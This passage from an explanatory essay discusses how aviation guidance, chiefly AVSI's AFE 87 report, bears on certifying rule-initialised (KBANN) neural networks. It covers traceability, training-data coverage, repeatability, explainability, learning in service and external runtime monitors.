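AVSI's *Final Report AFE 87* (2020) gives the most concrete list of obstacles in aviation. AVSI is a research cooperative, and this project's members included Airbus, Boeing, NASA and the US Federal Aviation Administration. The report makes recommendations, not rules, but it explains why the usual methods have trouble with neural networks.

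Certification of aircraft software depends heavily on traceability. Developers trace each requirement to the code that implements it, and each piece of code back to a requirement, so that the software contains no unintended functions. AVSI objects that engineers can list a neural network's weights and connections, but the list doesn't describe the intended behaviour.

KBANN partly addresses this. Before training, an engineer can trace the rule `TTGAC` to five links and a bias, and trace those links back to the biologists. But most links in the promoter network come from no rule and exist only because of the decision to connect everything. Training also alters the links that do come from rules. Definitional rules remain traceable because they get no extra links and their weights stay frozen. For all other rules, the developer must still prove or exhaustively check that the trained network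 meets its requirements.

The domain theory can also serve as a checklist for the training data. AVSI asks for data that cover every foreseeable situation in which the system will operate, contain enough rare examples and have reliable labels. If the theory includes rules about cracked tables and glass-topped tables, the developer can check that both appear in the data, alone and together, with heavy and light boxes. Situations missing from the theory, such as three-legged tables, will be missing from the checklist too. KBANN may need fewer training examples than an ordinary network, but it needs just as many for testing, because a given number of error-free tests supports the same claim about either network.

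The rules give the learning process a starting point that other people can inspect and reproduce. The developer must still record the random numbers added to the weights, the order of the examples, any penalty for departing from the rules and the reason for stopping. The approval would also have to cover one particular network, not a combination of 110 like the one behind Towell and Shavlik's main promoter result. *Testing and verification of neural-network-based safety-critical control software* (2019), a review of the literature, found that researchers had put little effort into repeatability, though it takes the term from IEC 61508 and may not use it quite as the York group does.

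Explainability seems to be the strongest point of a rule-derived network, but it may help with certification less than one would expect. According to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, EASA's proposed requirements apply regardless of the technology and include transparency and human oversight. A developer would therefore get no credit just for starting from rules, and would have to show that the explanations are accurate for the trained network and useful to the people who receive them. A pilot or warehouse worker who reads "unsafe because fragile" can rely on that explanation only if the "fragile" unit has kept its meaning, which has to be checked by testing the unit on labelled examples.

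The York proposal and the aviation industry differ most on learning in service. AVSI concluded that the first uses of machine learning in commercial aviation would be limited to systems that finish learning during development. Kurd and Kelly had also suggested in 2003 that a developer might permit learning before deployment but not after it. Their later lifecycle allows static learning to continue in operation, because the earlier hazard analysis is supposed to cover every change within the limits. An authority would need evidence that the software always enforces those limits, that every combination of permitted changes is acceptable, and that someone will notice when the operating conditions no longer match the analysis. The jet-engine work shows how difficult this last requirement is to meet.

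AVSI also recommends considering a monitor outside the network that intervenes when behaviour goes beyond set bounds, for example by switching to a simpler controller that engineers already trust. AVSI considers this adequate only if the monitor can detect the problem and act in time. A robot about to lower a box can stop, but an aircraft engine has to keep running. The expert's rules could be written into such a monitor as ordinary software, where training can't alter them and existing verification methods apply. The network itself would then not have to start from rules.
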